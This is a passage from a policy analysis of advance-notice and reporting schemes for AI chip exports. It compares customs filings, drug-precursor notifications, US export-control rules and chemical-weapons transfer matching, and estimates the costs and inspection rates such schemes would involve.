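For accelerators, the chip's model, serial number and immediate buyer are easy to report because the seller needs them anyway. The seller may not know which company will rent the chips or which building they will end up in. If those details were required, each notice would take longer than the three-minute figure suggests, and many of the answers would probably be guesses.

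### Why customs data are not chip notices

Customs filings show that companies can describe millions of shipments electronically before the goods move, but the filings do not give any authority an overall view of the accelerator trade.

The same six-digit commodity code can cover both a server with eight accelerators and a server that hosts websites, and ACAS filers may give a written description instead of a code. A search by code can therefore miss GPUs inside servers, as the Federal Reserve's import figures suggest. American export filings for controlled goods also carry an export-control classification, which is more specific. A field for the number of accelerators and their total processing performance would be better, and software could check the entries against a list of known models. This would be a small change to the form, though thousands of companies would have to update their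 systems.

An international scheme also couldn't rely on AES filings alone. AES covers only exports from the United States, so an accelerator shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia may never appear in it. Taiwanese and Malaysian customs will each have a record of the shipment, but someone would have to persuade both governments to share those records in a form that allows matching.

Two hours' notice is enough for software to check a recipient against a list of suspect companies and for an officer on duty to stop a pallet at the airport, but not for an inspector to reach a server plant. Governments could therefore work to a customs timetable if they wanted only to record each chip shipment, or to establish a clear breach when a record was missing. Only inspection before packing, which is the expensive part, would need a longer notice period.

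### Drug precursors

The existing system closest in size covers drug precursors, chemicals with ordinary industrial uses that traffickers also need to make drugs. Under Article 12 of the UN's 1988 drug trafficking convention, an importing country can ask for notice of shipments of the most tightly controlled precursors before they leave. The exporting government must then name the exporter and importer and give the substance, quantity, expected point of entry and expected dispatch date.

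Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through PEN Online (PEN stands for pre-export notification), a platform run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the UN-backed body that monitors the drug treaties. According to the INCB, governments send 30,000 to 35,000 notices in a typical year. In 2025 they used the platform to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments, or about 93 a day, with over 190 countries and territories taking part (UN News, 2026). The worked example for chips came to 45,000 a year for one border crossing.

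The "few dozen a year" comparison with nerve agents therefore looks too pessimistic. Through PEN Online, governments already send each other advance notices of dual-use goods in numbers close to the lower estimates for accelerators. Unlike a customs filing, each notice reaches an official in the importing country, who is better placed than the exporter to find out whether the buyer is a real factory.

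Importing authorities have viewed 85% of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since the platform began. If the same share applied in 2025, about 5,100 of that year's notices went unopened. An authority can also open a notice without answering it or checking the buyer, so the share that led to any inquiry must be lower than 85%, possibly much lower. The convention sets no deadline for a reply and does not make the export depend on receiving a reply. The two governments and their national laws determine how long the importing country has to object.

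A notice can stop a large diversion when someone acts on it. According to the United Nations in Ukraine, authorities used PEN Online in March 2025 to prevent the diversion of three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug. The chemical had come under international control only in December 2024. A chip scheme would need to add products just as quickly, since a new accelerator can reach the market every year.

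There is also a voluntary version, PEN Online Light, for chemicals that traffickers use but the convention does not control. Its users now regularly notify 66 importing governments of such shipments, according to the INCB. Countries that wanted to try advance notice for accelerators could start with a similar voluntary system, without waiting for a treaty. A government that wants to hide its purchases would not join, but a trial would still show how many notices the trade generates and how many of them officials open, which nobody knows at present.

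### The price of waiting

A notice period delays a shipment only if the goods would otherwise have left sooner. When it does, the basic cost is the return that the owner could have earned on the money:

cost = V × r × d ÷ 365

V is the value of the goods, r the yearly cost of capital and d the delay in days. For a $3 million rack at 10% a year, each day of delay costs $822, and 30 days cost about $24,700, or roughly $340 for each of the rack's 72 accelerators.

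This formula understates the cost for goods that age quickly. A tonne of uranium is worth about as much a month later, but an accelerator loses value as newer models appear, even if it is never switched on. If the rack lost a quarter of its original value each year, the yearly rate would rise from 10% to 35%. The rack would be worth nothing after four years, about the age when leading developers stop training their largest models on a chip. That rate is probably a little high, since an old rack can still be sold.

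| Delay to one $3 million rack | Capital cost at 10% | With loss of value at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (US export filing, by air) | $68 | $240 |
| 2 days | $1,600 | $5,800 |
| 14 days (normal nuclear notice) | $11,500 | $40,300 |
| 30 days (Schedule 1 chemicals) | $24,700 | $86,300 |
| 45 days (US companies' chemical notice) | $37,000 | $129,500 |

These are costs of actual delay, and the notice period can be much longer than the delay. What matters is how early the sender knows the details. If the rule requires N days' notice and the sender can name the goods, recipient and date L days before the planned departure, then:

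d = N − L, or zero if L is larger than N

A cloud company might order 500 racks in January for delivery from June. The supplier knows the buyer and the building five months ahead, and can probably fix each week's deliveries by early May. It files 30 days before each departure, while the factory is still building the racks, so filing causes no delay and adds no capital cost. Much of the accelerator trade consists of large orders like this, so multiplying $24,700 by the number of racks sold would greatly overstate the burden.

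A spare part is the opposite case, because nobody knows which chip will fail next. Suppose a $30,000 accelerator breaks and its replacement waits 30 days at the border. The basic formula puts the cost at only $247. But if the failure stops a whole eight-chip server worth $300,000, losing the use of that server for 30 days costs the owner about $8,600 at the 35% rate. The formula should use the value of all the equipment left idle, which may be far more than the value of the replacement chip.

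Keeping spares on site avoids this but means buying chips that sit unused. Regulators could also shorten the notice period for replacements, as the chemical treaty's parties did for small medical shipments of saxitoxin. Chip sellers might then describe new sales as repairs, so the shorter period would have to apply only when a faulty chip with a known serial number is returned.

### When plans change

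A longer notice period would require more amendments. As a rough illustration, suppose a shipment's date, quantity or recipient has a 1% chance of changing on any given day. An average notice would then need 0.02 amendments over two days and 0.3 over 30 days. For the 96,000 notices estimated for a full chip supply route, that comes to about 1,900 amendments a year with two days' notice and 28,800 with 30 days' notice. Including the recipient's side would double both totals.

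Some shipment details, such as the flight number, change more than others. The U.S. Census Bureau has compared exporters' filings with carriers' data and found that the carriers' transport details were more accurate than the exporters' estimates. Exporters already have trouble naming the right carrier or port when they file hours before departure. A flight number given a month ahead would be close to a guess, so a chip notice that required one would need correcting almost every time.

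The rule has to specify whether a correction restarts the waiting period. Customs systems generally let the filer update the record and proceed with the shipment. Under ACAS, the filer must correct any data that change after the first filing, up to the deadline for the plane's full cargo data, and the goods keep moving unless an officer intervenes. If every change to a chip notice restarted a 30-day wait, a shipment could leave only after 30 consecutive days without a change. At a 1% daily chance of change, the average wait would be 35 days. At 3%, it would be 50 days, and the 20 days beyond the original 30 would add about $16,000 to the capital cost of a $3 million rack. With a two-day wait, the same restart rule would add a couple of hours on average.

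Some changes, such as rerouting, should still restart the notice period. A plant in Mexico may finish ten racks for a data center in Texas and then learn that the building has no power yet. If the buyer sends them to its site in Norway instead, the goods and the owner are the same, but a different government now has to expect them. If the supplier sells them to another company, the authorities learn almost nothing about the new recipient from the original notice. If a change of buyer didn't restart the period, a smuggler could name a respectable buyer at first and substitute the real one on the last day.

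Split deliveries are less suspicious and more common. If the buyer of ten racks has room for only eight, the supplier must amend the first notice and file another for the remaining two. Because the recipient reports as well, the order produces six filings instead of two. At a few dollars each, the extra filings would be a minor expense. But if the second notice starts a new 30-day wait, holding the two racks costs about $49,000.

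The same arithmetic applies when a factory decides whether to group its shipments. Suppose a plant completes one rack a day for ten days. If it holds them all to travel under a single notice, the first rack waits nine days, the second eight, and the total wait is 45 rack-days, with a capital cost of $37,000. Sending each rack as soon as it is ready takes nine extra notices from the sender and nine from the recipient, which cost $1,800 even at $100 each. A supplier that can forecast each rack's departure will therefore choose the extra notices. Because filing is cheap, companies have little reason to group their shipments, and the number of notices the authority receives could be closer to the 112,500 in the single-rack version of the worked example than to the original 45,000.

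## Notice requirements already tried for AI chips

The United States has twice added an advance notice requirement to its export rules for AI chips. A 2023 rule required notice for some weaker chips. A January 2025 rule required it for mid-sized orders of powerful chips, but the government never enforced that rule. By the end of 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was controlling exports of the most powerful chips through licences and monthly reports.

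### Notice for weaker chips

American chip controls depend on total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

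In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip controls of the previous October. The revised limits, as given in Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), apply the strictest controls to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip's performance density (roughly its TPP divided by its silicon area) is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting around the controls with a larger number of small chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

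The same revision created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which let companies export certain chips without a licence if they told BIS first. Data-center chips above the strictest limits, such as the H100, did not qualify. The exception was meant for less powerful chips and for some not made for data centers. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that fell below the limits but could still defeat the purpose of the controls. BIS wanted advance notice of these sales and might later require licences for them.

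Exporters filed the notice through SNAP-R, BIS's online application system, and waited 25 days. BIS would then tell the exporter that it could use the exception and give it a licence number, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). The exporter also needed a written purchase order, so it could not use the 25 days to look for a buyer.

Despite its name, NAC worked more like a quick licence than like the chemical and nuclear notices, because the exporter needed an answer from BIS before shipping. BIS could block the sale by withholding that answer, and the exporter would then have to apply for an ordinary licence. In return, the exporter got a fixed timetable. The wait was also fairly cheap. At a 10% cost of capital, 25 days cost $685 for every $100,000 of goods, or about $2,400 if the chips also lost a quarter of their value each year.

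In April 2024 BIS split the exception in two. NAC still required exporters to give notice and wait before shipping to Macau, to countries under a U.S. arms embargo (including China, Russia and Iran), or to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of those places. A new exception, License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covered exports to a second group of countries, including Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, and required no notice.

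The division probably reflects how BIS treated licence applications. Under the 2023 rules, it presumed approval for the second group and denial for embargoed countries. If BIS expected to let Kazakhstan buy a powerful accelerator, it had little reason to examine the sale of a weaker one. For China, a notice gave BIS a chance to examine the buyer before the chips shipped.

ACA also covered transfers within China and the other embargoed countries. An exporter had to notify BIS before sending a gray-zone chip to a dealer in Shenzhen, but the dealer could then sell it to a company in Beijing without notifying BIS. Under NAC, BIS therefore learned in advance only about the first buyer. Any scheme that applies only at the border has this problem with resale, and it matters more for chips than for Schedule 1 chemicals, which the recipient is not allowed to pass on to a third country.

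### A threshold for mid-sized orders

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for powerful chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. An exception called Low Processing Performance (LPP) would have let each customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The White House put that at roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. According to a law firm's summary, the rule required exporters using this exception to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more.

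The table uses the TPP values in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* to convert both figures into equivalent amounts of hardware. The B200 is a Blackwell chip. The GB200 and GB300 racks each hold 72 Blackwell chips, and those in the GB300 are more powerful.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Smallest shipment that needed notice | Most a customer could receive in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 203 chips | 1,699 chips |
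| B200 chip | 36,000 | 89 chips | 747 chips |
| GB200 rack | 2,592,000 | 2 racks | 10 racks |
| GB300 rack | 3,888,000 | 1 rack | 6 racks |

Notice was for mid-sized orders. A university that bought two eight-chip servers would have been far below the notice threshold, and a cloud company that wanted thousands of chips would have needed another authorisation, normally a licence. In the worked example above, 37,500 of the 45,000 notices were for consignments of 16 chips. The LPP threshold would have removed all of those 37,500, because even 16 of the chips in a GB300 rack total only 864,000 TPP.

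The yearly allowance would also have limited the number of notices per customer. After eight shipments of 3.2 million TPP, a customer would have had only 1.3 million left for the year, so a thousand customers could have generated at most 8,000 notices a year. Very few schemes for chips have such a firm limit on the workload.

However, customers could have used the whole allowance without triggering any notice by splitting it into nine equal shipments of just under 3 million TPP. To prevent this, BIS would have had to add up shipments over a period, as the nuclear rules do over three months. A fixed threshold would also have covered more and more small orders as newer hardware came out. An exporter could have sent 202 H100s, or one GB200 rack, without notice, but not a single GB300 rack.

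Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that companies and allied governments had protested about the rule's effects. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and confirmed that it had never enforced it. The LPP threshold is therefore useful as a design, but it provides no evidence about how many notices exporters would have filed or what officials would have done with them.

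### Licences for H200s going to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence for powerful chips bound for China since October 2022, and until January 2026 it presumed denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review from 15 January for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. More powerful chips, including Blackwell, still face a presumption of denial.

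An applicant must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send China no more than 300,000. To check that limit, BIS needs running totals for China and the United States, which one shipment's papers don't provide, so the applicant must also state how many units it has already shipped domestically.

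The application must also list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and describe how the recipient will keep unauthorised customers from using the chips. A chip seller does not normally have this information and must get it from the recipient.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application says. The laboratory may test a representative sample it chooses, and it must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. This is the nearest American equivalent to the IAEA's inspection of nuclear fuel before packing, though a private laboratory does the checking instead of an IAEA inspector. The test covers only the chips' performance, so it cannot show whether the recipient will keep them.

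A chip that TSMC has packaged in Taiwan must enter the United States before it can go to China, because the case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States and testing has to take place there. An international notice scheme would then count two border crossings for that chip, instead of the one needed to ship it directly from Taiwan.

BIS expected the change to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. In the same document, BIS estimates that the average application takes 29.7 minutes, which would add up to almost 50 hours for 100 applications. Even the larger estimate probably covers little more than filling in the form, since 29.7 minutes is hardly enough time to collect supply data and details of remote users.

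A hundred applications can cover many chips. The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee and reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). If 100 applications had covered all of them, each would have averaged about 8,800 chips. Shipping the same chips 1,000 at a time would take 880 consignments, or about 55,000 at 16 chips each.

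One licence can cover many shipments because it is tied to a purchase order. Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company applying for a licence for powerful AI chips must submit the purchase order and state the total TPP. BIS then generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. An official decides once about the buyer, and the exporter can deliver the order in any number of consignments.

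The approvals do not show how many chips reached China, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s there. The January policy may therefore have been tested much less in practice than the number of approved chips suggests.

### Monthly reports on American companies abroad

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) effective from 19 November 2026, removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including LPP. It also requires licences for powerful chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will divert them. BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers how well each country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access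 To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

No licence is necessary if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the supplier reports to BIS every month. Each report must give:

- every party to the transaction and its role, with the headquarters of its parent companies
- the ultimate destination, and any end user other than the company receiving the chips
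- each product's export-control classification, name and stock number
- its TPP and the quantity
- the date of each export, re-export or transfer within a country.

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A report on chips that leave on 1 December 2026 is due on 4 January 2027, by which time the chips may have been in Malaysia for weeks. If chips leave on 31 December, the supplier has at most one full business day after the shipment to report them, so suppliers will have to collect the details as they ship, much as they would for an advance notice.

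Monthly reporting reduces the number of filings but still covers each shipment. A server maker that sends 300 shipments in a month to American cloud companies in Malaysia files one report accounting for all of them instead of 300 notices. Officials cannot use the report to stop any of those shipments, but they can use it to look for a customer whose purchases have suddenly doubled, or to add up the computing power that a company has acquired over several months.

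The supplier's report does not have to include serial numbers. If police later found an H200 in Shenzhen, BIS could see that 400 H200s had gone to a company in Malaysia, but not whether this was one of them. The recipient does not have to send its own report, so BIS has nothing to check the supplier's figures against. BIS can spot an impossible quantity or an unfamiliar end user in the report only if the supplier has told the truth.

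The Bureau of Industry and Security has long used after-the-fact reports. An earlier rule requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to report the number of units in each shipment, except when the goods go to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. November's rule is new in exempting suppliers from needing a licence if they file the reports. A supplier that stops reporting loses the exemption, so it has a strong reason to file on time.

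The November rule also covers chips whose computing power is used remotely. Anyone who exports powerful chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. This threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or five GB200 racks. BIS expects the seller to obtain details of how the data center checks its customers. If the data center won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

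Advance notice of shipments would be a poor way to catch later changes in who uses the chips. A data center with no Chinese customers on the day of shipment might later begin renting out more than 12 million TPP to such customers. The chips would not move, so a shipment rule would require no new notice. BIS instead treats the change of use as a transfer and requires the data center's owner or operator to get a licence.

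### What 400 H200s need at the end of 2026

The table compares how the present rules treat the same shipment, 400 H200s (6.3 million TPP), for each of five recipients. The licensing policies come from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and the January rule. The example assumes that no customer from an embargoed country will use the chips remotely.

| Recipient | What the exporter needs |
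|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No licence and no monthly report |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No licence, but a monthly report |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | A licence, which BIS decides case by case |
| Kazakh company in Kazakhstan | A licence, which BIS presumes it will grant |
| Chinese company in China | A licence, which BIS will presumably deny unless the sale meets the January conditions |

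None of the five sales requires advance notice, apart from the ordinary customs filing that the exporter must make a few hours before departure if the chips leave from the United States. Under LPP, a shipment of this size would have required advance notice.

BIS requires a licence even for sales to Kazakhstan, which it expects to approve. A licence lets BIS refuse the occasional suspect buyer, and it ties the sale to a purchase order of a definite size. With a notice, BIS would learn the same facts but would need another legal ground to stop the shipment.

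NAC may still apply to weaker chips going to China, which are the chips that matter least. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists LPP and another of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions among the provisions that BIS removed, but not NAC. If NAC does remain, it is the only one of the two notice procedures left.

### Notice to Congress

According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (January 2026), the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would require licences to export certain chips to China, Russia and other countries of concern. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving a licence, and Congress would have a formal way to block the export, under a procedure modelled on the review of major arms sales. American export rules already provide for prior notice to Congress of some exports of major defence equipment, according to CustomsMobile's *Special Reporting and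 Notification*.

This notice would concern a proposed licence, so the number of notices would depend on the number of applications. If lawmakers received one for each of the 100 extra applications that BIS expected in January, they would get about two a week. A congressional committee could read that many, early enough to object to a sale, but it would not know when each shipment was leaving.

The bill's opponents objected mainly to the power it would give Congress. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, said it would take control of chip exports away from President Trump and give Congress a veto. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a post with a similar complaint. The sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying points. The White House later helped shape the bill, adding provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers,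 according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be trackable. The version she described would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress still had to vote on the whole package. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it left a related chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the previous year's bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

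### When BIS has settled for a notice

BIS has relied on advance notice when it was willing to let most sales proceed but wanted to know about them first, as it did for gray-zone chips going to China and would have done for mid-sized orders under LPP. When it wants to decide who may buy, it requires a licence. For American companies in the five countries, it accepts a list the following month. BIS's summary of the November rule gives no separate reason for that exemption, but American investigators and courts can easily pursue an American parent company. An international body could not be sure of having the same power over the companies that report to it.

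The volume of trade does not seem to have determined whether BIS required a licence or only notice. The 880,000 chips approved for China went through licences, while BIS applied notice to a narrower class of weaker products. Officials can process a large volume under either system if each licence or notice covers a large order. The American rules are a poor test of whether an authority could handle hundreds of chip notices a day, because BIS has never required close to that many for powerful accelerators.

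Exporters may prefer a notice with a deadline to a licence without one. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, American technology companies reported that BIS's licence reviews were taking longer on average and that the companies could see less of their applications' progress. NAC's 25-day deadline at least let a seller give its customer a likely date. Sellers would lose that advantage if officials could restart the 25 days whenever they had another question.

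Companies also have reason to suspect that a notice requirement will turn into a licensing requirement. BIS's 2023 rule linked notification of gray-zone chips to possible licensing later, so an exporter that filed accurate notices might supply evidence for restricting its own products. A chip treaty could reduce that fear by limiting how governments may use the information, though companies would have to believe that the limits would last.

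A former congressman makes a broader objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects buyers of AI chips to turn to Chinese suppliers in the same way. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But the comparison is a much stronger argument against new licences than against a duty to report. The satellite rules could block a sale, which a notice alone cannot do, and Huawei has grown at home partly because Chinese companies can't buy the best American chips.

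Lawyers have questioned how far BIS can track chips after delivery. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress never passed it. If a court found that BIS had overstepped, the parts of the November rule that cover rented computing power would be at risk. The licences and monthly reports for the chips themselves rest on BIS's older power to control exports of goods, which could also support an advance-notice rule.

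## Reading and checking the notices

If officials only stored chip notices, they would have little more than a record to consult after something went wrong. To catch a false notice in time, they have to screen what arrives, compare the sender's report with the recipient's, ask about differences and inspect some of the goods. Comparing reports should be the easiest of these tasks, but the OPCW's results range from very good to very poor. For 2023, only one of 29 Schedule 1 transfers lacked a matching report. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 larger transfers (70%) of less dangerous chemicals, on Schedules 2 and 3.

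### Why chemical reports disagree

Schedules 2 and 3 include chemicals with large civilian markets. Triethanolamine, for example, is an ingredient in many cosmetics, but chemists can also turn it into nitrogen mustard, a blister agent. After the end of each year, every government declares to the OPCW how much of each chemical it sent to and received from every other country. Governments do not notify the OPCW of each shipment of these chemicals between parties to the Convention. Each of the 807 transfers is therefore a yearly total for one chemical and one pair of countries, and may include many deliveries.

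According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a discrepancy can arise when one country declares trade above a threshold and the other declares none, or when both declare it but their totals differ by more than the threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical such as triethanolamine, so a difference of 29 tonnes would not count as a discrepancy. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it ranges from one kilogram to one tonne.

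Many discrepancies have ordinary explanations. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes. Officials type the wrong figure, enter litres instead of kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because their country uses a comma as the decimal mark. Some name the wrong chemical, or count the whole weight of a mixture instead of only the controlled part. Sometimes one country has not filed a declaration.

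Timing can cause discrepancies because the totals follow the calendar year. If a chemical leaves one country in December and reaches the other in January, the exporter counts it in the first year and the importer in the second. The two countries' totals can then disagree in both years, even if both reported the delivery honestly.

National thresholds also differ. In one of the OPCW's examples, the importing country declares 2.6 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical and the exporting country only 1.2 tonnes. The exporting country's law requires companies to report only if they individually trade more than the threshold, so its total leaves out the smaller sellers. A chip rule that exempted small consignments could produce the same mismatch if one government applied the limit to each shipment and another to each customer's yearly purchases.

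Declarations can fail to match even when both sides are right. In another example, an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture that has its own registry number, while the importer declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The OPCW's comparison then shows three discrepancies for the same 58 tonnes. A similar mismatch could occur with accelerators if one side counted dies and the other counted packages.

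Customs codes probably contribute to the discrepancies too, although the 2022 guidance does not list them as a separate cause. Until 2017, phosgene shared one international customs code with six other controlled chemicals, so an official could not tell from the code which of the seven had crossed the border. New codes then separated most of the widely traded chemicals. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) asked governments whether they had adopted the new codes, but it attributed most discrepancies to differences in national rules and data collection.

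When two totals disagree, the OPCW writes to the governments, asking them to explain on a standard form. It corrects the declaration if a government admits an error, and it subtracts a late December delivery from both years' discrepancies. A government may also reply that it has checked its figures and found nothing wrong, which leaves the discrepancy unresolved. The OPCW (2022) has offered a course for customs trainers that covers the causes of discrepancies, and it added guidance to its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) on resolving them without disclosing confidential data.

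These efforts have hardly changed the overall rate of discrepancies. For 2019, the Stimson Center reports them in 581 of 817 transfers, or 71%. Training can reduce typing errors, but not the discrepancies that arise when two countries collect different data because their laws differ.

### From yearly totals to serial numbers

The 45,000 notices in the worked example for one border crossing would lead to about 31,500 queries a year at the 70% rate, or about 1,550 at the Schedule 1 rate of one in 29. If each query took an official two hours, the work would occupy about 37 full-time staff at the higher rate and two at the lower. An international body could afford either number of staff. The greater problem with 31,500 queries is that officials would struggle to pick out a smuggler's mismatch among thousands of honest mistakes and would get used to accepting excuses.

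Neither rate is a good forecast for chips. The 70% applies to yearly totals, where one bad report can make the whole total fail to match. Suppose each total covers 20 shipments, and each shipment has a 5.8% chance of an error large enough to cause a mismatch. The chance that at least one shipment has such an error is 1 − 0.942^20, or about 70%. If officials compared the same shipments one by one, only 5.8% would fail to match, which for 45,000 notices means about 2,600 queries. The 20 is assumed, and a difference in national law can affect a whole year's trade at once, but the calculation shows how much grouping shipments can raise the mismatch rate.

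The Schedule 1 rate is based on very few transfers. Adding the ten from 2022, one of which also lacked a matching report, raises the rate to two in 39, or about 2,300 queries for 45,000 notices. Small dealers in used servers would also make more mistakes than the countries that trade in nerve agents, which have specialised staff and only a handful of shipments to handle.

Accelerators are in some ways much easier to match than chemicals, because both sides can count whole packages and don't have to calculate concentrations. If each notice has a reference number that the recipient repeats on arrival, a shipment in transit on 31 December is just an open notice, and officials need to ask about it only if it stays open too long.

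Serial numbers make matching more exact but add opportunities for error. If a clerk had a 0.1% chance of mistyping each serial number, the chance of at least one mistake in a 720-chip consignment would be 51%, so companies would have to send the numbers as a file from the factory's records. The two sides would also have to list the same parts, since a rack, a server and an accelerator can each have a serial number. Even then, the lists may differ if a technician replaces a faulty accelerator before delivery.

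The recipient's report is useful only if the recipient scans the equipment that arrives. If the recipient could confirm the sender's list with one click, nearly all reports would match, but the match would show little because nobody would have counted the equipment a second time. Even with scanning, comparing the two reports can only reveal disagreements between them. It will miss cases where the sender and recipient agree on a lie, or where the recipient truthfully reports receiving the chips and then sells them on.

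### Choosing what to inspect

Software can screen every notice for missing fields, suspect companies and unusual orders. It can also compare a recipient's purchases with its past orders or with the size of its data center. But false notices are presumably rare, so most of the notices the software flags will be honest.

Suppose 20 of the 45,000 notices are false. A screen that flags 90% of false notices and 2% of honest ones would flag 18 false notices and about 900 honest ones. Only one flagged notice in 51 would be false, but inspecting 918 shipments at random would find far fewer false notices, about 0.4 on average. The 90% is a high estimate, because a competent smuggler will try to make the notice look ordinary.

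Some inspections should therefore be random, so that no shipment is safe just because its paperwork looks good. If inspectors examine a share *f* of shipments and *k* shipments are false, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Inspecting 5% of shipments gives a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 false ones. The table uses the same 45,000 notices.

| Share inspected | Inspections a year | 5 false shipments | 20 false shipments | 60 false shipments |
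|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 2,250 | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 41% | 88% | over 99% |

By comparison, the OPCW spent 2,223 inspector-days on 200 inspections of industrial facilities in 2024, but inspected only 3% of eligible Schedule 3 sites. A chip inspection should be quicker than an inspection of a chemical plant. If each one took two people two days, including travel, 2,250 inspections would take 9,000 inspector-days. If each inspector spent 150 days a year in the field, this would require a team of 60, which is large but not impossible.

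An authority could use those inspectors better by inspecting large consignments more often than small ones. In the worked example, inspecting 20% of the 7,500 large consignments and 2% of the 37,500 small ones also takes 2,250 inspections. This gives the authority a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 false large consignments, which together hold 14,400 chips, and a 33% chance of catching at least one of 20 false small ones, which together hold 320.

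A smuggler could respond by sending the 14,400 chips in lots of 16, but that would take 900 false notices. Even if inspectors checked only 2% of shipments, the chance of avoiding every inspection would be practically zero. Splitting the order makes each shipment less conspicuous but gives inspectors many more chances to catch a false notice, as long as small orders still require notice.

These percentages hold only if inspectors recognise every false shipment they see. If they recognise only half, inspecting 5% of shipments gives a 40% chance of catching at least one of 20 false ones, down from 64%. If the only false entry is the name of the final user, an inspector at the factory may recognise none, because the boxes hold exactly the chips that the notice describes.

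An inspection before packing can establish that the chips are real, are the declared model, and match the notice in quantity and serial numbers. At the destination, inspectors would have to find the same chips installed and running at a site with enough power for them. Only repeated checks could show that the chips stayed there.

Inspections also turn up many flawed declarations. The OPCW's inspectors recorded no uncertainties at the 200 facilities they visited in 2024, but they found issues that needed further attention at 11 and recommended fuller declarations in 108 cases. They also visited three plants that did not qualify for inspection, because of errors in their declarations.

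### The Super Micro servers

The largest American prosecution over AI servers is a good test of what notices could reveal. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to send a manufacturer's servers to China without a licence. The men were Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker.

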